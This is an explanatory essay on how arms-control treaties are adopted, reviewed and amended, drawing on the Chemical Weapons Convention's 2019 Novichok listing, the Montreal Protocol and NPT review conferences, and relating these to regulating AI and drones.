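# Review Conferences and Amendment Rules in Arms-Control Treaties, and Whether They Can Keep Pace with AI

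## How treaties are made, reviewed and changed

An arms-control treaty is a written agreement in which states limit or give up certain weapons, or accept checks on the ones they keep. Most of its text covers the weapons, but the last few articles, which lawyers call the final clauses, set out how a state joins, when the obligations begin, whether a state may exempt itself from some of them, and how members review and change the treaty. Because weapons technology often moves faster than governments renegotiate, these clauses strongly affect how long the rest of the treaty stays useful. Keeping a treaty current is especially hard with artificial intelligence, because the systems a drafter carefully describes this year may have little in common with those in use when the treaty takes effect.

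The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, gives drafters rules for most stages of a treaty's life, many of which apply only where a treaty has no rule of its own. The Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after joining it. But the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook from the office that looks after more than 500 treaties for the Secretary-General, treats the Convention's rules on adoption and amendment as a statement of customary law, which binds states even where the Convention does not apply.

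The rules are easier to follow with an example in hand. Suppose sixty states negotiate a treaty on drones, and its central article reads: no party shall hold more than 100 armed drones with a range above 500 kilometres. (The rule is invented, and probably not a very good one.)

### From a draft to a binding rule

Negotiation ends with adoption, which fixes the text but does not by itself bind any state. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough. The same majority can choose a different rule, such as consensus, in which the text is adopted without a vote if no state formally objects.

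If 54 of the sixty states attend and six abstain, 48 are voting under the common definition, which counts only votes for and against. A two-thirds majority then requires 32 votes, so the blocking minority, the smallest number of states that can stop the decision, is 17. Two thirds is one kind of supermajority, a required share of votes above one half. With a three-quarters requirement, the blocking minority would fall to 13, and under consensus it is one.

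States then sign the treaty, but for most multilateral treaties signature does not yet bind them. A state agrees to be bound through ratification (some treaties call it acceptance or approval), normally by depositing a document with the depositary, the state or organisation that has custody of the treaty. A state that never signed can join by accession, with the same effect. Even before ratification, Article 18 obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A government that signed the drone treaty and tripled its fleet while parliament debated ratification might be breaching this obligation.

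The treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it, each of which is then called a state party. The drafters choose the trigger, such as thirty ratifications. If they don't choose one, Article 24 of the treaty-law rules applies, and the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has agreed to be bound. Any one of the sixty could then keep the drone rule from ever taking effect.

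Waiting for a treaty to enter into force also delays amendments. According to the United Nations handbook, states cannot use a treaty's own amendment clause until then, so a rule can become outdated before states can change it in the ordinary way. The handbook's example is the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Industrialised states objected to its part on seabed mining, and the Secretary-General opened informal consultations in 1990. These led to a separate treaty that fixed the problem, which states adopted in 1994 and which took effect in 1996.

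### Exemptions on joining

A reservation is a declaration a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision on itself. Under Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Suppose a naval power joins the drone treaty with a reservation that leaves its ship-based drones out of the count. The other states normally have twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. The naval power becomes a party once one other state accepts the reservation. If a state objects, the treaty is still in force between it and the naval power unless the objecting state clearly declares otherwise. A state that accepts the reservation may leave out its own ship-based drones too, but only in its relations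 with the naval power.

This reciprocity works for rules about how two states treat each other, but it suits arms limits badly. A state cannot hold 130 drones towards one country and 100 towards the rest. The accepting states are still bound to one another by the full limit, so they get nothing in return for the exemption. Article 20 also has a stricter rule, under which a reservation needs every party's acceptance. It applies where the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state joined only on condition that the whole treaty would apply among all of them. Sixty states is probably too many for this rule to apply, so a drafter who wants its protection should write it into the treaty.

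### Review, and changing the meaning without changing the text

The Vienna Convention does not require the parties to a treaty to meet again, so drafters who want regular scrutiny must provide for a review conference, a meeting of the states parties, usually every five or six years, to examine how the treaty is working. The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook entry *Biological Weapons Convention* includes a typical clause, Article XII of the 1972 treaty against germ weapons. It called for a conference five years after the treaty entered into force, or earlier if a majority of the parties asked for one, and required the review to take into account new scientific and technological developments.

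A review conference can change how states interpret a treaty, although it does not itself amend the text. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaty interpretation must take into account later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) circulated thirteen conclusions on how this works by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these conclusions, a conference decision counts to the extent that it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means, regardless of how it was adopted. The agreement need not be legally binding, and a party's silence may amount to consent when the circumstances call for a reaction.

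According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the 2016 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention declared that the treaty covers all biological agents, natural or artificially created, however they are produced. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to this sort of statement, and no parliament had to ratify the declaration.

The technique has a limit, though not a sharp one. Under the UN General Assembly conclusions, parties who agree on a reading are presumed to intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it. The conclusions also note that states have not generally recognised amendment through practice alone. Parties to the drone treaty could agree that "armed drone" includes an aircraft sold with weapon mountings but no weapons, but not that "100" means 50.

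### Amendment

To change a treaty's text, states need a formal amendment. (Some treaties use "revision", usually for a more general overhaul, but in practice the two terms overlap.) If the treaty has no amendment clause, Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. The proposal must go to every state that has consented to the treaty, known as a contracting state, and each has the right to help decide how to respond and to negotiate the new text. The amendment then goes through the same stages as the original treaty, with the same default rules. States can adopt it at a conference by a two-thirds vote. It then takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented, unless the amending agreement sets a lower number.

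By default, an amendment is opt-in and binds only the states that ratify it. Suppose a treaty has fifty parties and thirty of them ratify a cut in the limit from 100 drones to 50, under a clause that lets the cut take effect among them. The limit of 50 then applies among those thirty. The limit of 100 still applies among the other twenty, and between them and the thirty. A state that joins the treaty later is bound by the new limit, unless it declares a different intention, but by the old one in its dealings with the twenty.

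The United Nations handbook counts these parallel regimes as a drawback of the usual approach. They are a more serious problem in arms control because a state cannot have one fleet size for some treaty partners and another for the rest. The thirty states must in practice keep to 50 while twenty possible rivals keep 100, and a government that foresees this has a reason to wait and let others ratify first.

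Article 41 also allows a smaller group of parties to change the treaty among themselves, if the treaty does not forbid it and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact. If the treaty sets a limit of 100, five neighbours could agree to lower it to 20 among themselves but not to raise it to 200, because they owe that limit to every other party.

### Four ways technology can overtake a rule

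A new weapon may fall outside a treaty's wording. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from more than 5,700 cylinders dug in along their front. Germany argued that gas from canisters was not a projectile, a point that Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, dismisses as hair-splitting. The argument was weak, since other Hague rules banned poison outright. But when a member of the British parliament asked that May whether any convention forbade gas released without a projectile, the minister, Tennant, replied that the actual terms covered only projectiles, although the object had obviously been to stop the gas and not the means of spreading it (Hansard, 1915). Later drafters learned from this and adopted the general-purpose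 criterion, which bans things according to the purpose for which they are made or held, and so covers later inventions. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces the criterion's first full version to a draft treaty of the 1930s.

A numerical limit can remain in force after it has stopped restraining what it was meant to restrain. The 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union essentially froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The number of launchers was a reasonable measure of striking power while each missile carried one warhead. But by 1972 the United States had already tested missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and the negotiators did not restrict them. The number of warheads kept growing under the freeze, which seriously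 undercut the value of the limits, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. This growth did not violate the agreement, and the negotiators knew about the technology when they left it out. A compute threshold, a legal limit set by the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, has the same weakness, because it also counts one thing in order to restrain another.

Sometimes a treaty's limit stays sound but the existing means of checking it are no longer enough. American satellites could pick out Soviet missile silos by 1961, according to *The technology of verification*, and the 1972 agreement relied on each side's own monitoring because neither would accept inspectors on its soil. *Verifying START*, from the Arms Control Association in Washington, acknowledges that mobile missiles are harder to count than fixed silos, but expresses confidence that inspections and cooperative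 measures in the next treaty would make up the difference. Since the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American and Russian treaties have also required data exchanges and on-site inspections.

The last danger is that a banned thing becomes easy to make. The germ-weapons treaty, for example, already covers artificial agents, but UNODA still warns that scientific advances could lead to breaches. Under the drone treaty, suppose that at signature only a state with an aircraft industry can build a drone of the forbidden range, and that ten years later a small workshop can build one with parts from a catalogue. The treaty's text is clear, the official count is right, and every government may be within its limit of 100. But the treaty limits only governments' own fleets, so it does not cover the drones in private garages.

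These failures need different repairs. An agreed interpretation may be enough to fill a gap in the wording, as the parties to the germ-weapons treaty showed in 2016. Changing a number requires an amendment or some quicker substitute, and new inspections require the consent of the states that will host them. To address the problem of the workshop, each government must be obliged to police its own territory.

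### What the drafter has to decide

Making a treaty's rules easy to change can deter states from joining, because a state ratifies a particular text. A government that accepts a limit of 100 drones does not know what it has accepted if the other parties can later vote the limit down to 50, and its simplest protection is never to join. The states with the largest arsenals have the most to fear from such a vote, and their absence would do the treaty the most harm. The United Nations handbook notes that amendments binding on all parties keep obligations uniform, but warns that some states may have trouble with them under domestic law. If every change needs every party's ratification, joining is safe, but the rule may be obsolete before the last parliament has voted. Each decision in the final clauses is partly a trade-off between the risk that states will stay out and the risk that the rules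 will become obsolete.

The drafter first has to decide which rules can change without an amendment. Technical detail can go into an annex, a part of the treaty that holds lists or specifications and may have its own, easier procedure for changes. Under an opt-out procedure, a change binds every party except those that object within a set time. Under the stricter no-objection procedure, a change is approved if no party objects in time, but a single objection stops it or sends it to a vote. The drafter then has to set the date of the first review conference, the interval between later ones, and what the delegates may decide there.

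The drafter must set the vote needed to adopt an amendment to the main text and, separately, decide which states it will bind and when. If adoption is easy but ratification is slow and optional, states may adopt many amendments that few of them observe. Clauses on reservations and withdrawal also affect how these rules work, since a state that can leave on short notice has less to fear from being outvoted, and other states have less reason to rely on it.

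Even carefully drafted treaty clauses can lead to deadlock, especially where the parties decide by consensus. States that want a new rule may then put it in a protocol, a separate agreement attached to the treaty that states join individually. Or they may leave the forum and negotiate their own treaty, quite possibly without the states whose weapons worried them.

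## Deciding which rules can change without an amendment

Drafters who fear deadlock over amendments can reduce the need for them by defining the main ban by purpose and putting the details in an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 parties, does both. After a nerve-agent attack in 2018, its parties had to test how well this approach works.

### Purposes, lists and numbers

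Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban purely by purpose. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same general-purpose criterion to chemicals. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and keeps only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. "Toxic" means able to cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through chemical action on life processes. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine, but putting that chlorine in an artillery shell makes it a chemical weapon. Fifty tonnes of nerve agent would also count as a chemical weapon, even if the laboratory holding it claimed to be testing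 gas masks, because the quantity is too large for that purpose.

Rules based on purpose already cover later inventions, but they are harder to check because inspectors can't measure intent the way they can weigh a chemical. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no lists of agents, also has no inspectorate. Exceptions to these rules can also cause disputes later. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, and by 2021 its parties were voting on what that exception covers.

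A list gives inspectors and customs officers something definite to look for, but it covers only what its drafters knew about and were willing to mention. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew by the 1990s about the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, but left them out of the negotiations for fear of exposing their sources and advertising a new weapon. The list was therefore out of date before the treaty opened for signature, and even a quick updating procedure would not have helped while the governments that knew stayed silent.

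Numerical limits are the easiest rules to check, but they probably become outdated the fastest. A party can comply with a limit, such as the launcher freeze of 1972 or a compute threshold for AI models, while the danger grows.

The chemical treaty's ban on weapons is not limited to the chemicals it lists. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and has the strictest rules on declarations and inspections. But under the annex, the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. The annex is reprinted in the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal, but the chemical escapes routine inspection, so a state that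 obstructs an update to the schedules can delay inspections.

The drone treaty could copy this arrangement. Its main article would limit all armed drones with a range above 500 kilometres, and an annex would name the models that inspectors count. If a manufacturer redesigned and renamed a model, the new version would not be on the list until the next update, but each aircraft would still count towards the limit of one hundred.

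### The chemical treaty's procedure for technical changes

A full amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a special conference at which no party votes against it. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV also provide a quicker route for annex changes on "matters of an administrative or technical nature". All changes to the Annex on Chemicals take this route. The drafters excluded some annex provisions from it, chiefly the rules on challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection on another's territory, and two sections on protecting confidential information. A change to these provisions could expose a military site even if its sponsors described it as administrative or technical.

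A state party starts the procedure by sending its proposed text and supporting information to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The Director-General promptly passes these to all the parties, the depositary and the Executive Council, whose 41 members the parties elect. Any party may add information.

Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General must work out all its possible consequences for the treaty and circulate the result. The Council must send every party a recommendation with its reasons within 90 days of the same date, which leaves it 30 days if the Director-General uses all 60. The parties then have ten days to acknowledge the recommendation.

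They then have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If nobody objects, the proposal is approved or rejected as the Council recommended. If even one member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, which decides it "as a matter of substance". This means the Conference first seeks consensus and, if it finds none, decides by a two-thirds majority, as The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* explains.

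An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of it, unless the Council has recommended or the Conference has decided on another period. No parliament has to ratify it. Under this no-objection procedure, a party that objects can force a vote, but it cannot opt out of the change if it loses.

A proposal that nobody opposes therefore takes at most 360 days (90 for the recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force), plus a little time for paperwork. If there is an objection, the proposal has to wait for the Conference, so the added delay depends on when the Conference meets.

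### Adding the Novichoks

On 4 March 2018, in Salisbury, England, an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with a Novichok. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. On 30 June two residents of nearby Amesbury were exposed to the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, later died. The attack broke the general-purpose ban. But the schedules did not include the Novichoks, so nobody had to declare a laboratory that made them.

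The parties took seven months to start the procedure. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the delay partly to a misunderstanding. Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules on 4 April, and two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft a change. Neither suggestion started the process, because that takes a formal proposal from a state party. That summer the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of experts, recommended considering an update, but it could not start the process either. A drafter who wants quicker updates could give such a panel, or the Director-General, the right to propose changes formally.

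The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October to add two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. At the end of November, Russia submitted five proposals. Two covered parts of the same families, as Costanzi and Koblentz explain, and a third covered a single Novichok that the joint proposal had missed. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that Russia presumably chose because the United States had studied them as weapons during the Cold War. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks.

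The Council took up the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day review period. It met for about two and a half hours and recommended adoption by consensus, though Russia disassociated itself from the decision, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019). The Council considered Russia's package on 25 February. The European Union (2019) was ready to accept the first four elements, but the OPCW's staff had concluded that the fifth did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted them as a single package, all five failed. Young Journalists Club's *UK, US join countries opposing Russia's plan to expand ban* (2019), an Iranian news report and not a strong source, put the vote at 20 to 9 against.

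This vote exposed a gap in Article XV. The article covers cases where the Council recommends adopting or rejecting a proposal, but here the Council had only failed to recommend adoption, as Russia pointed out in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019). The parties worked around the gap. The OPCW's staff had sent every party a note of the outcome, Burundi objected to the note, and the Conference later treated that as a valid objection, as the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. One more sentence in the treaty, sending any proposal without a recommendation straight to the Conference, would have prevented the problem.

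Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April, the same day as Burundi's objection and a few days before the period ended. Both proposals then had to wait for the Conference in November. The table shows the joint proposal's timeline, with dates from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), its consolidated text and Kelle.

| Stage | Completed | Months taken | Limit in Article XV |
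|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury attack to formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 7.4 | none |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 1.9 | 60 days from receipt |
| Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 1.0 | 90 days from receipt |
| Russia's objection | 9 April 2019 | 2.8 | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation |
| Conference's decision | 27 November 2019 | 7.6 | next session |
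| Notification to the parties | 10 December 2019 | 0.4 | none |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 5.9 | 180 days from notification |

The process took 27 months from the attack and just under 20 from the proposal. (Kelle gives 20 June as the date of entry into force, but 180 days from the notification is 7 June.) Officials met every deadline, so the time was spent in stages for which the treaty sets no short limit, mainly waiting for a sponsor and for the Conference. Without the objection, the change could have been in force by about mid-October 2019.

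The objection delayed the change by eight months, but it also led to broader schedules. At the end of April, Russia proposed talks to merge the two texts. The three sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, and in September Russia dropped its fifth element, which had too little support to pass. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus with a single stroke of the gavel. This added the carbamates and the extra Novichok to the schedules, neither of which was in the joint proposal. The lack of a veto probably helped, because either side could have lost a two-thirds vote and so had a reason to settle.

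The delay also weakened inspections, because parties that had already dismantled a facility for the new chemicals did not have to declare it. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia had announced the demolition of the centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet weapons chemists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that if the buildings were gone by June 2020, Russia would have nothing there to declare. A drafter could prevent this by requiring states to declare every facility that existed on the day the change was proposed.

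The new list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and OPCW analysis found a nerve agent that appeared on no schedule. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several chemicals added that June. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of such gaps in April. Each of the joint proposal's two entries covers a family of molecules, defined by a formula with interchangeable parts, so a chemist cannot escape it with a small alteration. The entry for the extra Novichok from Russia's proposal covers only one chemical, which leaves its close relatives unlisted. Listing chemicals by family makes a list last longer, but Navalny's case suggests that the treaty still needs its general ban to cover what the list misses.

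### Deciding the meaning of an exception by vote

The parties handled a dispute over the treaty's exception for law enforcement differently. In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling it with an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system. The hostages were freed, but 125 people died from the chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. It is unclear whether the treaty allows police to use such aerosols. It permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and "including" suggests that police may use more than tear gas. But the types and quantities of a chemical must also be consistent with the permitted purpose, and the Scientific Advisory Board had found that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because the dose varies across a room and people react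 differently.

On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), in which it "decides" that such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it. A two-thirds majority of the 95 votes cast was 64.

The sponsors said the decision would create no new obligations and require no changes to the treaty, as quoted in slides by Dando (2020). Before the Conference took up the matter, the Russian Federation called the understanding a way of circumventing Article XV and its requirement of full consensus for amendments. After the vote, its envoy complained to TASS, the Russian news agency, that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, although there were about 10,000 of them, some used in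 farming and medicine. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained because of the procedure and said it did not object to the aim.

Legally, the decision is an interpretation by the treaty's main political body. It changed no text and added no chemical to a schedule. The Conference relied on its Article VIII powers to review scientific developments and decide questions that the Council brings to it, and did not invoke Article XV. The decision's legal weight is less clear, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to agree on an interpretation, and ten of them had just voted against this one. The decision is good evidence of how 85 governments read the treaty, and they would find it awkward to act otherwise. Russia can still argue that the decision does not settle what Russia agreed to. If the sponsors are right that Article II already ruled out such aerosols, that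 argument fails because Article II would bind Russia regardless of the vote.

The vote also came slowly. The sponsors' joint statement *On the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement* (2021) recalls that they submitted the draft in October 2019, after more than a decade of advocacy. The draft then took about 26 months to reach a vote, longer than the Novichok proposal, although no waiting period followed. The Conference allowed for revisiting the question by basing the understanding on the current state of science and telling the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the subject under review.

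### Two models from outside arms control

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten those limits without ratification. Under Article 2(9), a meeting of the parties can adjust the amounts and deadlines for chemicals that the treaty already controls. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary sends it out, and it binds every party, including any that voted against it.

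The parties used this power almost at once. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In London in June 1990 they agreed instead to phase them out completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The procedure also saved time. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, after about eight months. An ordinary amendment adopted at the same meeting to control new chemicals took effect in August 1992, after about 25 months, and only for the states that had ratified it.

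Parties to the ozone treaty can easily change its numbers, but changing its list of chemicals is hard. The chemical weapons treaty takes the opposite approach. Its parties can add to the list fairly easily, but they cannot use the quick procedure to change what a party must give up.

Shipping uses a different system under the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which is overseen by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed positive acceptance from two thirds of the member governments. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect, mostly because governments did not get around to accepting them. For most technical rules, the 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, a form of opt-out in which governments that do not object are treated as having accepted.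 Once two thirds of the governments present and voting adopt an amendment, it counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period they choose of at least one year. It is blocked if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objecting governments have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, it enters into force six months after acceptance for all governments except those that objected.

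Under the normal rules, the procedure takes at least 18 months, which is slower than an undisputed change to the chemical schedules. Its advantage is that shipyards and governments know on the day of adoption when the rule will probably take effect, and a government that does nothing no longer delays the others.

### Why security treaties delegate so little

Most arms-control treaties that allow quick changes limit them to technical matters, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The New START treaty of 2010 let a joint American and Russian commission change its protocol without a formal amendment, but only if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The commission could not, for example, have lowered either country's warhead limit.

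The obvious reason is that losing a vote on arms can do a state more harm. A government that loses a vote on CFCs has to pay for different refrigerators. One that loses a vote on missiles may have to give up weapons that it thinks prevent an invasion, and may suspect that the other states voted to weaken it. An opt-out protects the losing state but creates the unequal limits that arms-control treaties try to avoid. Shipping rules can still work with a few objectors because a ship below the common standard may have trouble in foreign ports, which gives its owner a reason to comply anyway. A state that opts out of a lower limit on drones can keep its drones without facing similar pressure.

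Governments also have less trustworthy evidence to vote on in arms control than under the ozone treaty. Ozone scientists publish their measurements, and the treaty's expert panels can check them. The OPCW's advisory board examined the Novichoks in 2011 and 2018, but according to Kelle it could not confirm the chemical structures in the open literature. The governments that knew more kept it secret. A council with power over weapons limits would often have to rely on one rival's claims about another.

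Delegation also raises a democratic concern, because diplomats could change a country's main obligations without going back to its parliament. Supporters can fairly reply that parliaments delegate technical decisions all the time, and that a legislature can order its government to object. But under the chemical treaty an objection only leads to a vote, and under the ozone treaty there is no right to object.

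Even so, delegation has considerable advantages. The change binds every party on the same day, so no government gains by letting others go first. A lone objector has to defend its position before the whole membership and can be outvoted. The Novichok case also suggests that the fear of majorities overriding a great power is exaggerated. Russia objected, negotiated and got most of what it had asked for, even though its relations with the three sponsors were very poor that year.

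That case is weaker evidence for letting states change limits on the weapons themselves without an amendment. Novichoks were illegal from the start, so the vote decided only what states must declare and open to inspection. No industry stood to lose either, because the agents had no peaceful uses, according to the OPCW's advisers. Adding a model to the drone treaty's annex would be a similar decision, but cutting the limit from 100 drones to 50 would be much more like an ozone adjustment.

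A drafter can still delegate a little of this power by fixing its bounds in the main text. The drone treaty might let two thirds of the parties lower the limit by up to ten drones every five years, but never below 70. A parliament would then know the lowest limit it could face, and the parties could respond to moderate changes in technology without a new round of ratifications. But the drafter would have to guess about the future when setting the bounds. If small workshops made long-range drones cheap within three years, cutting each official fleet by ten would hardly matter, and the parties would need an amendment.

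## Scheduling and running a review conference

The parties can handle details through an annex procedure, but they also need a regular occasion to ask whether the treaty as a whole still works, which the review clause provides. The table sets out the review clauses of seven treaties, including five not yet introduced. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons, obliges them to pursue disarmament, and bars its other members from acquiring any. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as booby-traps and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Two later treaties ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions respectively, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans nuclear weapons outright.

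| Treaty and year of entry into force | First review | Later reviews | Mandate | Can the conference itself amend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1970 | After five years | Every five years, if a majority of parties asks | Check that the treaty's purposes and provisions are being realised | No, a separate conference must |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | After five years, or earlier if a majority asks | None in the clause | As in the NPT, plus new science and technology | The clause is silent |
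| CCW, 1983 | After ten years, if any party asks and no conference has met | None fixed in the clause | Review scope and operation, consider amendments and new protocols | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Within a year of the end of the fifth year | After the tenth year, then every five years unless the parties decide otherwise | Review operation, including new science and technology | No, a separate conference must |
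| Mine-ban treaty, 1999 | After five years | If any party asks, at least five years apart | Review operation, decide requests for more time to clear mines | No, a separate conference must |
| Cluster-munitions convention, 2010 | After five years | If any party asks, at least five years apart | Review operation, decide requests for more time | No, a separate conference must |
| TPNW, 2021 | After five years | Every six years unless the parties agree otherwise | Review operation and progress towards the treaty's purposes | Yes |

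Some of these clauses don't require a second conference. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention, which UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* reprints, provides for only one. The parties still meet about every five years because each conference has agreed to hold another. The CCW's parties do the same. According to a United Nations paper for their fifth conference, the second one called the third, for 2006 at the latest. This practice works only as long as no state objects, whereas the NPT's clause lets a majority call the next conference, so no single state can prevent it.

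A bigger choice is whether to let the conference amend the treaty. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference* quotes the CCW's clause, which lets the conference consider any proposal to amend the convention or its protocols. The first such conference used this power in May 1996 to rewrite the protocol on mines. The power lets delegates fix a fault at the same meeting where they find it. But proposals may crowd out the review, since governments will naturally focus on the texts that might bind them.

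### One review cycle

The NPT has the most elaborate cycle. Its parties decided in 1995 to hold a ten-day preparatory committee in each of the three years before a conference, with a fourth if necessary, according to NTI, a Washington research group on nuclear risks. The next conference is due in New York in 2031. The preparatory committee will meet in Vienna in July 2028, in Geneva in 2029 and in New York in 2030, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). The process therefore stops for more than two years after the May 2026 conference.

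The preparatory committee settles dates, officers and other practical matters. It is also supposed to recommend what the conference should decide, but it rarely does. At its last session before the 2026 conference, in May 2025, the committee agreed on dates and elected Viet Nam to the presidency but made no recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026).

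The conference then adopts its rules of procedure. Under the NPT's rules, delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president defers the vote for 48 hours, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide. The parties have never adopted a final document by vote. A text passed over the objections of the nuclear-weapon states would not commit them and would be poor evidence of an agreed interpretation of the treaty.

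Three main committees do most of the work, roughly covering disarmament, the checks against proliferation, and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Each is supposed to send agreed language to the president, who assembles a single draft. The draft usually reviews the past five years and then sets out new commitments. The unsuccessful 2022 draft had 187 paragraphs of review and 102 of commitments, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). Delegates also adopt a procedural report on who attended and who chaired, and they did so in 2026 even though everything else failed.

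### What a final document changes

A final document can't amend the treaty, but it can record an agreed interpretation, which carries weight only to the extent that the parties agreed on it. In the 2010 NPT final document, a note at the head of the review section describes the review as "the responsibility of the President" and as reflecting the proceedings to the best of his knowledge (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The parties had agreed on a plan for future action but not on the review, so a lawyer can cite the review section only as the President's summary.

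The biological weapons conferences have used the technique more effectively. The drafters could not have had genetic engineering in mind in 1972. The first review conference, in 1980, recorded that the ban in Article I had proved broad enough to cover recent scientific developments. In 1986 the parties named genetic engineering and biotechnology among the fields the ban covers, and in 1996 they added applications of genome studies.

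Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also avoided an amendment by agreeing on how to interpret the treaty. Article I bans making and keeping biological weapons but does not mention using them, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use. In 1996 Iran proposed adding the word "use". The conference instead recorded that any use of germs or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes would violate Article I. This interpretation was easy to accept because a state can hardly use a weapon without first having it, and it did not require ratification by national parliaments.

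These statements confirmed the ban's breadth more than they extended it, because Article I already covered agents "whatever their origin or method of production". They are still useful because they make it harder for a government to argue, as Germany did about gas cylinders in 1915, that a new method falls outside a treaty's wording. But agreement on the meaning does not secure compliance. The Soviet Union joined in the 1986 statement while running a very large secret biological weapons programme.

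The NPT's 1995 conference made a decision that bound every party at once. Article X gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The parties chose indefinite extension without a vote, according to the United Nations' *The 2005 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty*. No parliament had to ratify the decision, because the treaty itself had given the conference that power. Drafters who want a conference's decisions to be binding must write that power into the treaty.

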